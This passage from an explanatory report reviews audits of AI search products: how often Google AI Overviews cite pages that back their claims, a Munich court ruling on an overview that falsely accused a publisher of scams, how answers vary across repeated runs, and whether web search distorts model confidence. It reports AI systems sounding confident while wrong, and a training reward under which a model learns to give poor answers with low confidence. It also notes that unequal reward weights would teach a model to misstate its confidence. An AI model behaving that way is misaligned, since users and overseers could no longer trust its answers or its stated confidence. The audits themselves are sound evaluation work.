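2. A program collected the full text of the cited pages, except those on social media and video sites.
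3. The same model compared each claim with all the collected pages and gave it one of five labels.

The table shows the labels, with the share of the 98,020 claims that received each.

| Label | Share | Example claim | What the cited pages contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | The same fact |
| Vague | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m. | That time, but for the 2025 ceremony |
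| Ambiguous | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film | 2023 on one page, 2024 on another |
| Incorrect | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon | A flight around the Moon without entering orbit |
| Omitted | 7.0% | Tickets for Coachella 2026 are available on AXS | No mention of AXS |

The last three labels add up to 11.0%, or about one claim in nine. An average overview contained 13 claims, so between one and two of them lacked proper support. In 42% of the overviews, every claim had support.

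The labels seem fairly reliable. Two people rechecked 100 of them, 20 from each category, and agreed with 98. Both of the model's errors favored Google. The first step, extracting the claims, was less reliable. In 100 overviews, the model extracted 1,379 claims but missed another 273 facts, so the 11% figure applies to most, but not all, of what the overviews contained.

Oumi found a much higher share of unsupported claims, 33%. Part of the gap probably comes from the text each team checked the claims against. Xu and colleagues searched the full text of every cited page they could collect, while Oumi used only the passages that Google's links highlight, plus the page titles and addresses. If an overview took a fact from elsewhere on a cited page, Xu and colleagues would count it as supported and Oumi would not. The teams also used different questions, so neither figure is the overall error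 rate of AI Overviews.

### Why an unsupported claim can be true

A claim that the cited pages don't support may still be right. For example, Coachella may well sell tickets on AXS even if none of the cited pages mentions it. The model could have learned this in training or found it on a page that Google didn't cite.

In other cases, the support existed but the researchers couldn't see it. About 60% of the incorrect and omitted claims came from overviews that cited at least one social media or video page. If those pages supported every such claim, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. In the climate category, only 48% of claims had support, largely because weather forecast pages had changed by the time the program collected them. Xu and colleagues therefore treat their figures for omitted and incorrect claims as an upper limit on how often AI Overviews misrepresent their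 sources.

Support and correctness were only loosely connected in Oumi's results. About 29 of every 33 unsupported claims were in overviews that answered the question correctly. However, Oumi checked only the answer against a reference, so some of the overviews' other claims could have been false.

Support doesn't guarantee truth either. The AI Overview about Jake Paul's boxing match had a source for its false claim, the satirical Facebook post.

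In the audit, support was highest for health, at 95%, and politics, at 94%, where errors can do more harm than in sport or entertainment. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, the sites cited in AI Overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all the results on the same page. The first three ordinary results scored slightly higher than the overviews' sources, though, and a hurried reader would probably have opened those. Xu and colleagues also found that source quality and support were largely independent, so citing better pages wouldn't by itself stop a model from adding claims that the pages don't contain.

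### Whether wrong answers sound different

Readers would know when to click a link if wrong answers sounded doubtful. In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested now-outdated versions of eight AI search tools. It gave them excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles but signalled doubt in only 15 of its answers, so at least 119 wrong answers carried no warning.

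The later audits don't show whether this has improved, because they measured correctness and expressed confidence separately. Oumi graded whether answers were right, but not how sure they sounded. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) graded how sure answers sounded, but on debate questions, which have no agreed answer.

DeepTRACE is a method for auditing ordinary AI search products and "deep research" agents, which search repeatedly and write a long report. The researchers collected answers to 303 questions in August 2025. Specialists in fields such as medicine and meteorology contributed 135. The other 168 came from ProCon, a website that presents both sides of public controversies, and many were leading, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?"

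For each debate question, a language model rated how confident the answer sounded on a scale from 1 to 5. These ratings had a correlation of 0.72 with those of human annotators on 100 answers. The model also labelled each statement in the answer as for, against or neutral. An answer counted as one-sided if it had no statements for or no statements against, and as overconfident if it was one-sided and scored 5 for confidence.

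Among the ordinary search products, Perplexity stood out for its confidence and one-sidedness. More than 90% of its debate answers scored as very confident and more than 83% were one-sided, so at least 73% were both. Bing's chat product and You.com sounded less confident on the same questions.

To measure support, the researchers built a grid with a row for each statement and a column for each source, and had a model mark which sources supported each statement. A relevant statement with no mark in its row counted as unsupported. The model's marks correlated at only 0.62 with human judgements, so the last column of the table is approximate. "Think Deeper" is Copilot's mode for longer research.

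| System | One-sided | Overconfident | Unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, ordinary search | 69.7% | 16.4% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5, deep research | 54.7% | 15.2% | 12.5% |
| You.com, deep research | 63.1% | 19.6% | 74.6% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 63.1% | 5.6% | 97.5% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% | 90.2% |
| Gemini, deep research | 80.1% | 11.2% | 53.6% |

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues count hedging as a relative strength of deep research agents. At least 73% of Perplexity's answers were overconfident in ordinary search, compared with 5.6% in deep research. But GPT-5 had nearly the same share of overconfident answers in both modes, so longer research may not be the cause of the difference.

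A cautious tone wasn't a sign of good sourcing. Copilot never gave an answer that was both one-sided and very confident, but nearly all its answers were one-sided and most of its statements lacked support. Perplexity's deep research mode had the second-lowest share of overconfident answers but the highest share of unsupported statements.

The test showed that in 2025 a popular search product could present contested questions as settled almost every time. These results don't measure calibration, though. A confident, one-sided answer may be justified if the evidence points one way, and a question that begins with "why" invites reasons for only one side.

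The study also bears on Google's point that people can check the answers. In the three ordinary search products, only 40% to 68% of citations led to a page that supported the sentence. Sometimes another page in the product's list supported the sentence, but the product cited the wrong one.

### The Munich ruling

Munich Regional Court I (2026) considered whether links could serve as a legal defence in a judgment of 28 May. The plaintiffs were a publishing house and its subsidiary. In January 2026, someone searched Google for the name of their online shop and the German word for "scam", which autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "yes" and described dubious business practices, including subscription traps. A search six days later produced a different text with similar accusations.

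The system had mixed up the publishers with other companies. One cited source was a law firm's article that warned about another business and didn't mention the publishers. None of the linked pages made the connection that the overview made.

Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, that the links made this clear, and that users know they shouldn't trust AI-generated text blindly. The court rejected these arguments and held Google directly liable, because the overview was a new statement in Google's own words. It accepted that readers might be able to check the links, but held that the chance to disprove a statement doesn't normally excuse whoever made it. The judges compared the overview to a newspaper headline, for which a publisher can be liable even if the article corrects the impression it gives.

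The overview's wording also mattered to the court, which observed that the text made sense by itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The German original, LG München I (2026), adds that users therefore generally have no reason to check the answer. The judges also saw a tension in Google's defence, because the feature would lose much of its usefulness if everyone treated the overviews as unreliable and had to check every link.

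This reasoning leaves open whether a warning would have protected Google. The court counted the lack of one in the overview against the company but didn't say what warning would be enough. A general notice that AI makes mistakes seems unlikely to suffice, since the court wasn't persuaded by the argument that users already know this. A specific warning, such as one saying that the system had found no page connecting the publishers with the scam, would have been far more informative and would have weakened the accusation.

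The case gives little support to the idea of correcting errors as they are found. The publishers complained on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. According to the publishers, a search on 10 February still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews did include a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

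Even that correction didn't remove the need for an injunction because, according to The Decoder's summary of the ruling, nothing prevented the system from generating the same claims again. A newspaper can correct an article once, but a system that produces one accurate AI Overview may still repeat the error in a later one.

The ruling is only a preliminary injunction about statements that damage a company's reputation, and it wouldn't make Google liable for every wrong date or football score. In Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026), a Google spokesperson says that the case concerns "specific and narrowly defined errors" and that the company plans to appeal.

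### What links can do in place of confidence

Links work best when a reader already has reason to doubt a particular claim. They show who published the information, and a reader who opens the page can find that the overview has misread it, as with Artemis II. An omitted claim is harder to catch. The reader would have to look through all the cited pages, typically eight in Xu and colleagues' sample, and would then know only that the claim wasn't there.

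Links also don't show which answers need checking. At 91% accuracy, a reader who checked everything would go through about 11 overviews, on average, to find one wrong answer. The type of source helps little. Popular Science reports that accurate overviews cited Facebook 5% of the time and inaccurate ones 7%. That implies about a 12% chance of error for an overview that cites Facebook, compared with 9% overall. A useful confidence signal would identify a small group of answers with a much higher risk of error.

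Google could show how well each page supports each sentence, using scores like those that once came with its developer version. That would reveal many claims that the linked page doesn't make, but it wouldn't help when the page is wrong or when good pages disagree.

The ibuprofen couple could both follow Google's advice to check their answers. Suppose the wife's answer links to a health magazine that permits an occasional dose, and her husband's links to a hospital page that advises against it. Each opens the link, finds that the page supports the answer, and becomes more confident in it without having seen the other's page.

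## How much answers change when a question is repeated

To find out how common conflicting answers like the ibuprofen couple's are, researchers send the same question to a live product many times. Their audits show that sources and lists change a great deal between runs. There is much less evidence on how often the advice itself changes.

### Fifty runs of 200 questions

Busch-Geertsema and colleagues audited ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity with 200 questions. They asked each system every question 50 times from Germany and 50 times from the United States, without logging in, and collected 60,000 responses between 11 and 14 July 2026. They took 150 of the questions from two existing collections, one of which consists of real chatbot conversations, and wrote the other 50 themselves. The questions are divided equally among facts, health, science, local matters and products.

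A system would plausibly answer each of the 200 questions with a list. The researchers left out questions with a single answer, such as who carried the US flag at the 2014 Olympics, so their results don't apply to simple look-ups.

Two runs of the same question began with different items 32% of the time. The table gives the averages for each system. Rank-biased overlap gives the most weight to the top of the list.

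| System | Same first item | Jaccard index | Rank-biased overlap | First item changed at least once in 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 72% | 0.63 | 0.73 | 67% |
| Gemini | 66% | 0.60 | 0.68 | 74% |
| Perplexity | 66% | 0.57 | 0.67 | 81% |
| All three | 68% | 0.60 | 0.69 | 74% |

The median list had six items. At a Jaccard index of 0.60, two lists of that length would share four or five.

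When two lists began with different items, the change was often in order rather than content. In 41% of these cases, each list contained the other's first item, and in 23% neither did. Of the 1,200 combinations of question, system and country, 315 had the same first item in every run, and only 65 had the same list in every run.

Changes on the web can't explain much of this, because the 50 runs typically took between three and seven minutes. Runs close together in time were no more alike than runs further apart.

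Differences in the search query and the cited sites explain only part of the variation between answers. ChatGPT runs that used the same search query had an average rank-biased overlap of 0.77 when they cited different sites and only 0.82 when they cited the same ones.

Busch-Geertsema and colleagues did not check whether any of the answers were right, so the 32% is not an error rate and can't show whether a user who got the less common answer was worse off.

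### Which questions and which system

Switching to another system changed the answer more than repeating the question did. Two runs of one system had an average rank-biased overlap of 0.69, compared with 0.51 for runs of two different systems. The gap was widest for open-ended questions, at 0.23, and narrowest for questions with settled answers, at about 0.10. To avoid bias, the researchers sorted the questions by how consistently they were answered by whichever system was not part of the comparison.

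When asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala, a buffalo race, first in all 200 of their combined runs. Perplexity named the same three sports in all 100 of its runs, and Kambala was not among them. Both answers may be right, since the state has more than three folk sports. For 14 of the 200 questions, an item that one system almost always listed first never appeared in another system's answers.

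A question's topic barely predicted how stable its answers were. Differences between individual questions accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in consistency, and topic for only 3%. Answers to health questions were about as stable as answers to product questions. Subjectivity was the only feature with a clear effect. After adjustment for other features, questions with objective answers scored about 0.2 higher on rank-biased overlap than questions of taste.

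Country mattered little on average, but it made a noticeable difference on at least one system for about one question in six. Answers to the questions the researchers wrote were more stable than answers to those from the two collections, by 0.13 to 0.15. An audit that relies on questions its researchers wrote may therefore make these products look more consistent than they are in ordinary use.

### Changes in sources

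In their comparison, Grossman and colleagues found that repeating a query also changes the sources. Sources may be slightly more stable for real users than in automated audits. When one of the researchers ran the queries by hand from a signed-in browser, the rank-biased overlap was 0.73 for AI Overview sources, versus 0.69 in the automated test.

Two people rarely type a question exactly the same way, so Grossman and colleagues also made trivial edits to 200 queries, such as changing "what is" to "what's" or "United States" to "U.S.", or adding a question mark. The table compares the resulting overlap in sources with the overlap between repeats of the unedited query.

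| System | Same query twice | Trivial edit |
|---|---|---|
| Google's ranked list | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| AI Overviews | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The plain repeats came from a different sample of 100 queries, so the drops are approximate. Still, an apostrophe seems to affect AI Overviews a good deal and hardly affects Gemini, whose sources already changed a lot between identical queries. The type of device also had an effect, as the overlap for AI Overviews was 0.53 between a phone and a computer.

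Over longer periods, the turnover is greater. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, ran their queries in July and August 2025 and again in September. AI Overviews shared only 18% of their pages across two months, and ordinary results 45%. The audit had one run per date, so by itself it can't separate a lasting change from the ordinary variation between runs. But Grossman and colleagues found overlaps of 66% and 78% between simultaneous runs. Although the two teams used different queries, the gaps are large enough to suggest that many of the sources really had changed.

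How often AI Overviews appear is more predictable. Xu and colleagues found that the share of trending queries with an AI Overview stayed broadly level over 40 days, apart from jumps around major events, including one to 32% on the day of the Artemis II launch. Because the trending queries changed from day to day, this doesn't show that any particular query keeps its overview.

Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on that point in *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO*. They run a company that measures how often AI search systems cite its clients' websites. In July 2026, they sent 100 fixed queries on commercial subjects to Google three times a day on six days. An AI Overview with sources appeared on all six days for 91 queries, on some days for five, and never for four. The cited pages were less stable, and a second request on the same day returned only about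 two-thirds of the pages from the first.

### Changes in substance

New sources need not lead to new advice, because many pages contain the same information. Two audits seem to support this.

For each query, Kirsten and colleagues used a language model to list the concepts that appeared in any system's response, then calculated the share that each response covered. These shares barely changed between the two dates, despite the turnover in sources.

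In their audit of Reddit Answers, Goyal and colleagues ran each question three times, about five hours apart, and found a similar contrast. The median Jaccard index of the retrieved posts was 0.60 for questions from large communities and 0.43 for questions from small ones. The similarity of the answers was nearly the same for both groups, at 0.91 and 0.89. To measure this similarity, the researchers had a model turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content, then compared the lists. On this measure, identical content scores 1, and answers to different questions from the same community scored about 0.33.

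In large communities, the averages combine the 42% of pairs of runs that retrieved exactly the same posts with the remaining pairs, whose median overlap was only 0.26. Reddit Answers was most consistent in whether it refused to answer, with its three runs agreeing 99.5% of the time. It declined about 1% of the questions.

Neither measure can rule out a reversal of advice. The two ibuprofen answers cover the same concepts (the drug, the interaction and the question of safety) but disagree on whether to take the tablet. A system could also cover 75% of the concepts on both dates without covering the same ones. Similarity scores can stay high even when a single "not" reverses the advice.

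There is some evidence that an answer's wording changes along with its sources. Across the edited queries, Grossman and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between the similarity of an AI Overview's sources and the similarity of its wording, and 0.55 for Gemini. They measured wording by word overlap, so these correlations don't show that the meaning changed.

### Valid alternatives and contradictions

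Some variation is harmless. In an example from Busch-Geertsema and colleagues, 50 runs of a prompt about board games on one system produced 105 different items. One person's list might start with a strategy game and another's with a party game, without either person getting bad advice. This would count as very inconsistent in an audit, but returning the same few games every time would arguably serve people worse. Answers to subjective questions are less consistent in general, which fits this interpretation.

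Other variation is plainly a fault. Kirsten and colleagues asked Google whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre. The first AI Overview answered no and listed Soria's neighbours. Five minutes later, the AI Overview answered yes and described where the two regions touch. A day later it answered yes again. The question has only one correct answer, so at most two of the three responses were right. Average confidence above 67% would therefore have been too high, but all three responses were worded as plain fact.

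The Soria question was one of 209 that Kirsten and colleagues chose to test for such reversals. Each can be answered with yes, no or something in between. They ran every question three times, the second after five minutes and the third after 24 hours, and set the temperature to zero on the systems that allow it. A language model then classified the answers. The table shows how often the classification differed from the first run.

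| System | Changed after 5 minutes | Changed after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with optional search | 9% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-4o Search | 16% | 17% |
| AI Overviews | 17% | 16% |
| Perplexity Sonar | 27% | 28% |

The waiting time made almost no difference, so most of the changes came from repetition itself, not from new information on the web. The figure for GPT-4o with optional search may be low partly because that system rarely searched.

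These rates almost certainly overstate the problem for ordinary questions. The researchers kept only close calls, questions for which another language model put the chance of a "yes" between 40% and 60%. They also counted a change from "yes" to "it depends", which is not a full contradiction. Some of the questions have no firm answer, such as whether it is rare for K-pop songs to have fully Korean titles, which depends on what counts as rare. The systems also date from 2025.

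Even on close calls, repeated runs agreed far more often than chance would predict. Across all the systems, 55% of answers were affirmative, 19% negative and 26% mixed. If a system picked each verdict at random in those proportions, two runs would differ 59% of the time, more than twice the actual rates.

Web pages disagree on many of these questions. When Kirsten and colleagues classified the top ten ordinary search results one by one, all ten gave the same verdict for only 16% of the questions. A reader of the AI answer would normally get a single verdict, which might change if they asked again.

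### How many runs an audit needs

The right number depends on what the auditor wants to know. To rule out a rare but dangerous answer, an auditor needs many runs. If a system gives that answer with probability r, the chance that k independent runs all miss it is (1 − r)ᵏ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that k clean runs leave plausible:

highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

Mehri and colleagues use this formula for sources that fail to appear, but it works equally well for answers.

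| Runs without the dangerous answer | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 50 | 6% |

If three runs don't produce the dangerous answer, the system could still give it more than half the time. The formula also assumes the runs are independent. If the company stores an answer and reuses it, 50 identical responses may amount to a single run.

The number of runs needed to find a system's most common answer depends on how much more often that answer appears than the others. Suppose a system gives answer A 55% of the time and answer B 45% of the time. A would be the majority answer 61% of the time with seven runs, 69% with 25 runs, and about 84% with 101 runs.

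Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found the same difficulty in practice. In seven out of ten combinations of question, system and country, the most common first item led the next by at least 40 percentage points, and eight runs were almost always enough to identify it. When the lead was 10 points or less, eight runs were enough 51% of the time and 25 runs were enough 60% of the time. For close cases, they recommend reporting how often each item comes first instead of naming a single top item.

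A common recommendation is to run each query seven or eight times. The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* traces this number to a study by Schulte and colleagues that used a small set of Swiss queries and at most ten repetitions. The survey treats the number as a starting point and advises auditors to continue until the margin of error is small enough for their decision.

Auditors who want to track change over time need at least two runs on each date. If an AI Overview cites a hospital page on Monday but not on Tuesday, Google may have stopped using the page, or Tuesday's run may have omitted it by chance. One run a day can't distinguish these explanations, however many days the audit lasts. Mehri and colleagues prove this for a simple model in which a system draws its citations from a changing pool of sources.

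They sent 100 queries to ChatGPT three times on each of 12 occasions over six days, and compared the websites that the answers cited. The average Jaccard index was 0.30 for runs on the same occasion and 0.28 for runs on different days. Nearly all of the turnover between days would therefore have appeared in an immediate repeat. Someone who ran each query only once a day would have seen most of the cited sites change overnight, and might have blamed an update.

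Adding questions to an audit doesn't make up for running it on too few dates, because a change the search company makes on one day can affect every question at once. In a simulation by Mehri and colleagues, the usual 95% margin of error captured the true value 76% of the time with 25 questions, but only 16% of the time with 1,600. The extra questions narrowed the margin without removing the error they all shared.

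Asking more questions reduces ordinary sampling error, but a large batch can still mislead. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) describes 200 queries about running gear on OpenAI's search product. Tom's Guide received 9.5% of the citations and Runner's World 6.0%. With the margins of error, the ranges were 5.5% to 12.5% for Tom's Guide and 4.0% to 8.0% for Runner's World, so the lead could have been due to chance.

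### Grading contradiction and correctness together

None of these audits shows how often a live product gives conflicting answers to questions that have a right answer, or which of those answers is right. To find out, researchers would have to ask the product each question repeatedly, grade each answer for correctness, and check each pair of answers for contradictions.

Accuracy or agreement alone can mislead. Suppose two systems each answer 200 questions ten times, and both are right in 80% of their runs. System A is right every time on 160 questions and gives the same wrong answer every time on the other 40. System B gives the right answer eight times and the same wrong answer twice on every question. Pairwise agreement is 1 for System A and 0.64 for System B. A majority vote over the ten runs would correct all of System B's errors but none of System A's.

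*Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) comes closest to this design. It tested five language models on 270 questions about online security and privacy, asking each model every question ten times, and graded the answers for quality and consistency. The share of questions with inconsistent answers ranged from 2.6% for Llama 4 to 10.4% for Qwen 3. A question counted as consistent if its answers were more likely to support each other than not, so some questions that passed could still have had conflicting answers. The paper tested models rather than search products, whose answers could disagree more because their sources change.

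One of its examples shows why quality scores can't replace a check for contradictions. The question was whether HTTPS, the encrypted connection used by most websites, makes a site safe. In one run, Claude 4.7 answered that HTTPS guarantees two things, encryption and a check on the site's domain name. In another, it answered firmly that HTTPS guarantees only encryption. Both answers scored 9 or above for quality.

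The hardest answers to grade would be those that are correct for different people, like the two about ibuprofen. A grader who marked both as correct would miss that neither includes the condition it depends on.

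## Whether searching the web makes confidence more deserved

A system that searches the web gets more answers right, so its confidence is more often justified. But search might also make it more confident in the answers it still gets wrong. Researchers disagree about the overall effect on calibration, partly because they measure different things.

As part of Kale's tests of August 2026, four models answered 783 questions about facts from before their training ended, such as who ran the Open Knowledge Foundation in 2016. They answered once without search and once when allowed up to two searches, and reported their confidence each time.

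| Model | Accuracy, no search | Accuracy, search | ECE, no search | ECE, search | Brier, no search | Brier, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

Accuracy rose for every model, while both calibration measures got worse. The numbers don't support Kale's conclusion that search made the models "systematically overconfident".

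### Checking the arithmetic

GPT-5 is right 90.7% of the time, so even if it reported 100% confidence in every answer, overconfidence would add only 0.093 to its ECE. Its reported ECE is 0.17, so at least 0.077 must come from answers on which it was not confident enough. Its average confidence can therefore exceed its accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points. The same calculation gives a limit of 3.8 points for GPT-5-mini and 5.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 could have been much too confident on average.

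The Brier scores are even harder to explain. A model that reports 50% confidence in every answer scores 0.25 whatever its accuracy, and all four models scored worse than that with search. GPT-5's wrong answers can account for at most 0.093 of its score of 0.29. The rest must come from its right answers, and GPT-5 would typically have had to report only about 53% confidence in them. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is about 43%, and either would be severe underconfidence.

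For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two measures also conflict with each other. If all the answers in a bin have the same confidence, then

Brier score ≤ ECE + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

This gives a maximum of 0.32, or 0.36 after allowing for differences within ten-point bins. The reported score is higher, at 0.41. Swapping the two columns would remove this conflict, but it would make GPT-5's ECE 0.29, three times what overconfidence could produce. Kale's discussion also matches the columns as printed. The paper doesn't give the formulas or the number of bins.

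The accuracy figures are also inconsistent. Kale separately counts how answers changed on the questions that each model chose to search. GPT-5 got 131 of these wrong with search, but an accuracy of 90.7% over 783 questions allows only 73 errors. Including the questions it answered without searching, its accuracy is about 82%. At that accuracy, overconfidence alone could produce the ECE of 0.17 but not the Brier score, because a model that is only ever overconfident can't have a Brier score above its error rate.

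The models may really have been underconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tests, but substantially underconfident on easy ones. Search makes factual questions easier, and models might not raise their confidence enough to match. A processing error could also explain the result, such as software recording a missing confidence figure as zero. Average confidence for right and for wrong answers would help distinguish these explanations. Without those averages, the table is good evidence that search raises accuracy but poor evidence that it inflates confidence.

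### What a page should do to confidence

The claim that search inflates confidence doesn't depend on that table. A retrieved page should make a model more confident only if it is evidence for the answer. Suppose a model is 50% sure that an occasional ibuprofen is "usually safe" with lisinopril, and the only alternative is "not recommended". If health pages get such questions right 80% of the time, one page that supports "usually safe" should raise the model's confidence to 80%. A second page, written independently, should raise it to 94%, and a third to 98%.

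If the second and third pages copied the first, confidence should stay at 80%. A page about lisinopril that never mentions painkillers should leave confidence at 50%. A model that bases its confidence on the number of pages, or on how relevant they look, will be too confident in both cases. Copying may be hard to detect from short extracts on different websites.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, tested how two open models of about 8 billion parameters react to unhelpful text. They gave the models a passage containing the right answer, either alone or with two other passages. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the other passages to be irrelevant, on topic but unhelpful, or supportive of a wrong answer.

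Adding irrelevant or merely related passages raised average confidence, although these passages contained no evidence for any answer. The models' confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. When given the contradictory passages, the models picked one side of the contradiction and were about as confident on average as with the good passage alone, but their expected calibration error (ECE) rose by roughly a third.

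Liu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that retrieved text can raise confidence without justifying it. However, they used small models and artificial passages, and they didn't test whether copies of one passage raise confidence as much as independent passages do.

Xuan and colleagues explain the effect by comparing search with tools that run code. A model that writes a faulty program often gets an error message, but a search nearly always returns something, even if the pages are wrong or irrelevant. The model may therefore treat having searched as "due diligence" and assume a page supports its answer because the page shares words with the question. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it to account for their results and didn't test it separately.

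### More confidence in the remaining errors

Those results come from a small Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. Xuan and colleagues compared the model without tools, the same model with instructions for using a tool, and a version trained by reinforcement learning to use the tool. The table shows average confidence on questions that all three set-ups got wrong.

| Questions | Tool | No tool | Instructions only | Trained to use tool |
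|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| MATH-500 | Code | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |

The model became more confident in its wrong answers when it could search, and less confident in them when it could run code. But only two to five points of the increase with search appeared when the model was given instructions without training. The rest came with the training, which rewarded correct answers and may itself have raised confidence. The comparison between tools is also imperfect because the search questions were factual and the code questions were mathematical.

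Xuan and colleagues say that search markedly worsened calibration, but their measure covers only wrong answers. On Natural Questions, search with instructions raised accuracy from 15.5% to 34.3%. If average confidence without search was about 88%, it exceeded accuracy by about 72 points. With search, the gap could have been at most about 66 points, even if the model had reported 100% confidence in every answer. Overall calibration therefore probably improved, although the model became more confident in its wrong answers.

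Better sources can improve calibration further. The trained model got 34.8% of SimpleQA Verified questions right when it searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, with an ECE of 0.61. When it searched the live web, accuracy rose to 76.2%, so even full confidence in every answer would have produced an ECE of only about 0.24. A company could therefore truthfully report a large improvement in calibration even if the remaining wrong answers sounded just as confident as before, or more so.

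### Finding out how sure the experts are

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, reach a more favourable conclusion about search. They took 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists attach labels such as "medium confidence" to their findings. They hid the labels and asked models to choose among low, medium, high and very high. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right label 48.7% of the time without search and 89.3% of the time with it. Letting a smaller Gemini model reason for longer mostly made it overstate the experts' confidence more.

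The model had to report how sure the IPCC's scientists were, rather than how sure it was of its own answer. The IPCC prints its confidence labels in public reports, so a search could find the original sentence with the right label attached. The models weren't asked how sure they were of the labels they chose, so the 89.3% score doesn't measure whether their own confidence was deserved.

The result therefore doesn't contradict the evidence that search makes models more confident in their wrong answers. It suggests that search can help by finding doubt that experts have already expressed. If a medical page rates the evidence against taking ibuprofen with lisinopril as weak, an AI search system could include that rating in its answer. This wouldn't help where the pages overstate how certain the evidence is.

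### Forecasts

When a model forecasts an event, its probability is both the answer and the confidence. Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, had ten models forecast 150 yes-or-no events from Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on such outcomes. Each model made forecasts at five points before each event was settled, with and without search. The score compares the model's Brier score with the market's:

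skill = 1 − (model's Brier score / market's Brier score)

A score of zero means the model did as well as the market, and higher is better. Search improved the overall score of all ten models, but the effect depended on the subject.

| Subject | Models that search helped | Average change in skill |
|---|---|---|
| Macroeconomics | 10 of 10 | +0.96 |
| Sports | 10 of 10 | +0.39 |
| Finance | 5 of 10 | +0.07 |
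| Science and technology | 4 of 10 | −0.03 |
| Politics | 3 of 10 | −0.08 |

The average losses are tiny and, with 30 events per subject and no margins of error, could be chance. GPT-5.2 had a much larger loss in politics, where its Brier score almost equalled the market's without search and was 48% higher with search. Lee and colleagues suggest that public web pages may lack the information that matters in some subjects. Their results don't isolate calibration, because Brier scores also reflect accuracy.

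### Training search agents to report their confidence

If search makes models too sure of their errors, developers could train them to discount what they find. Xuan and colleagues first tried the reward described earlier, which gives a point for a right answer and deducts the squared gap between confidence and outcome. Under that reward, right and wrong answers both score zero when the model reports 0% confidence, so a model that faces many hard questions can learn to give poor answers and report low confidence in them. The small Qwen model's ECE on Natural Questions fell from 0.53 to 0.09, but its accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%.

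Their replacement keeps the rewards for right and wrong answers apart:

- right answer: 1 + β₁ × (1 − (1 − q)²)
- wrong answer: −β₂ × q²

Here q is the stated confidence, and β₁ and β₂ set how much calibration counts. A right answer always earns at least 1, and a wrong one never earns more than 0. If the two weights are equal, the model does best by reporting its confidence honestly, and the formula is equivalent to the earlier reward with less weight on calibration. Unequal weights would teach the model to misstate its confidence. For example, if β₁ is twice β₂, a model with a 60% chance of being right does best by reporting 75%.

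The table compares this reward with one that counts only right answers. The questions come from SimpleQA Verified, which the researchers didn't use in training, and the models searched the 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary reward | Accuracy, new reward | ECE, ordinary reward | ECE, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 34.8% | 36.6% | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.7% | 40.9% | 0.44 | 0.15 |
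| Qwen3 4B | 42.2% | 41.8% | 0.29 | 0.11 |

AUROC rose by five to six points for each model, so the models did more than lower all their confidence figures. On the live web, the new reward changed accuracy by less than one point, and Xuan and colleagues report that calibration improved there too. This is good evidence that training can reduce the problem, at least for small models that give short answers.

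Liu and colleagues instead trained models on about 2,000 examples in which the model judges whether each passage is useful before answering. ECE improved by 10.9% on the kind of questions used in training and by 8.0% on others. Under one of their rules, the model should fall back on what it learned in training when passages contradict each other. That rule is doubtful for web search because it could favour outdated advice when an old page and a new safety warning disagree about a drug.

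How well a correction to a model's confidence works may also depend on how much the model searches. *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (2026) studied systems that use their confidence to decide whether to search again. Adjusting the models' confidence figures lowered expected calibration error (ECE) for up to two retrievals, but at three retrievals it raised ECE for all three models tested.

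### Newer models and harder questions

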